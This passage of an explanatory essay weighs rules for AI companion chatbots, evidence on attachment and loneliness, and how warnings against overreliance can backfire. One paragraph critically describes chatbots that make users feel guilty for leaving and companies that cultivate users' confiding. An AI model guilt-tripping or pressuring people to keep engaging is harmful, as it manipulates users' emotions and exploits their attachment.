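CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* reports that the rules exclude task-focused products such as workplace assistants and education platforms. The exclusion makes sense for a tool that only sorts invoices, but people often use general-purpose assistants for company, so a product's purpose is a poor guide to whether users will become attached to it.

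There seem to be no published penalties or court rulings under either law yet. Both laws took effect recently, and California's first company reports aren't due until July 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the laws have reduced attachment.

### Choice, company and useful advice

Adults are free to devote themselves to a football team or a poet they will never meet, so it isn't obvious why anyone should stop them from loving a chatbot. The evidence of harm to ordinary users is also limited. The 21-day trial found no overall effect on people's social health. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews research on people who lost an AI companion or saw it change, and notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI as a clinical disorder.

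But some people become attached to a chatbot without choosing to. They start by asking for help with a spreadsheet and gradually begin to confide in it, and the company may then try to keep them doing so. Freedom of choice is a persuasive reason to let adults have warm AI companions, but a poor defence of chatbots that make people feel guilty for leaving, because users have more choice when leaving is easy.

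A colder AI might also drive away people it could have helped. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2026)* reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The UBC trial found no such benefit after two weeks. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which talking to a chatbot may have left people lonelier. These results could all be right if the relief is brief. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and similarly found stronger evidence for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots than for lasting relief of loneliness from companions.

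Companies can make an AI warm without making it needy. Wang's two AIs seemed equally warm, and an AI can still be friendly when it corrects people. Changing an existing companion is riskier, as Replika users' distress showed, so companies could introduce changes gradually or start with new users.

Measures against overreliance can also go too far. The person in the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time, gets 900 of 1,000 questions right by always following an AI that is right 90% of the time. If a general warning made them keep their own answer in a random tenth of the 420 disagreements, they would gain 6 correct answers and lose 36, for a total of 870. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same warning would raise their score from 500 to 510.

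A warning that helps people with an unreliable system could therefore harm them with a better one. Showing people how often a system has been right on similar questions would avoid this problem, since a better record would encourage them to follow its advice more. Companies could do this for tax rules or drug doses, where someone can check the answers. For Maria's decision, they would first have to track many people who took or declined such jobs, and even then nobody would know how the other choice would have turned out for each person.
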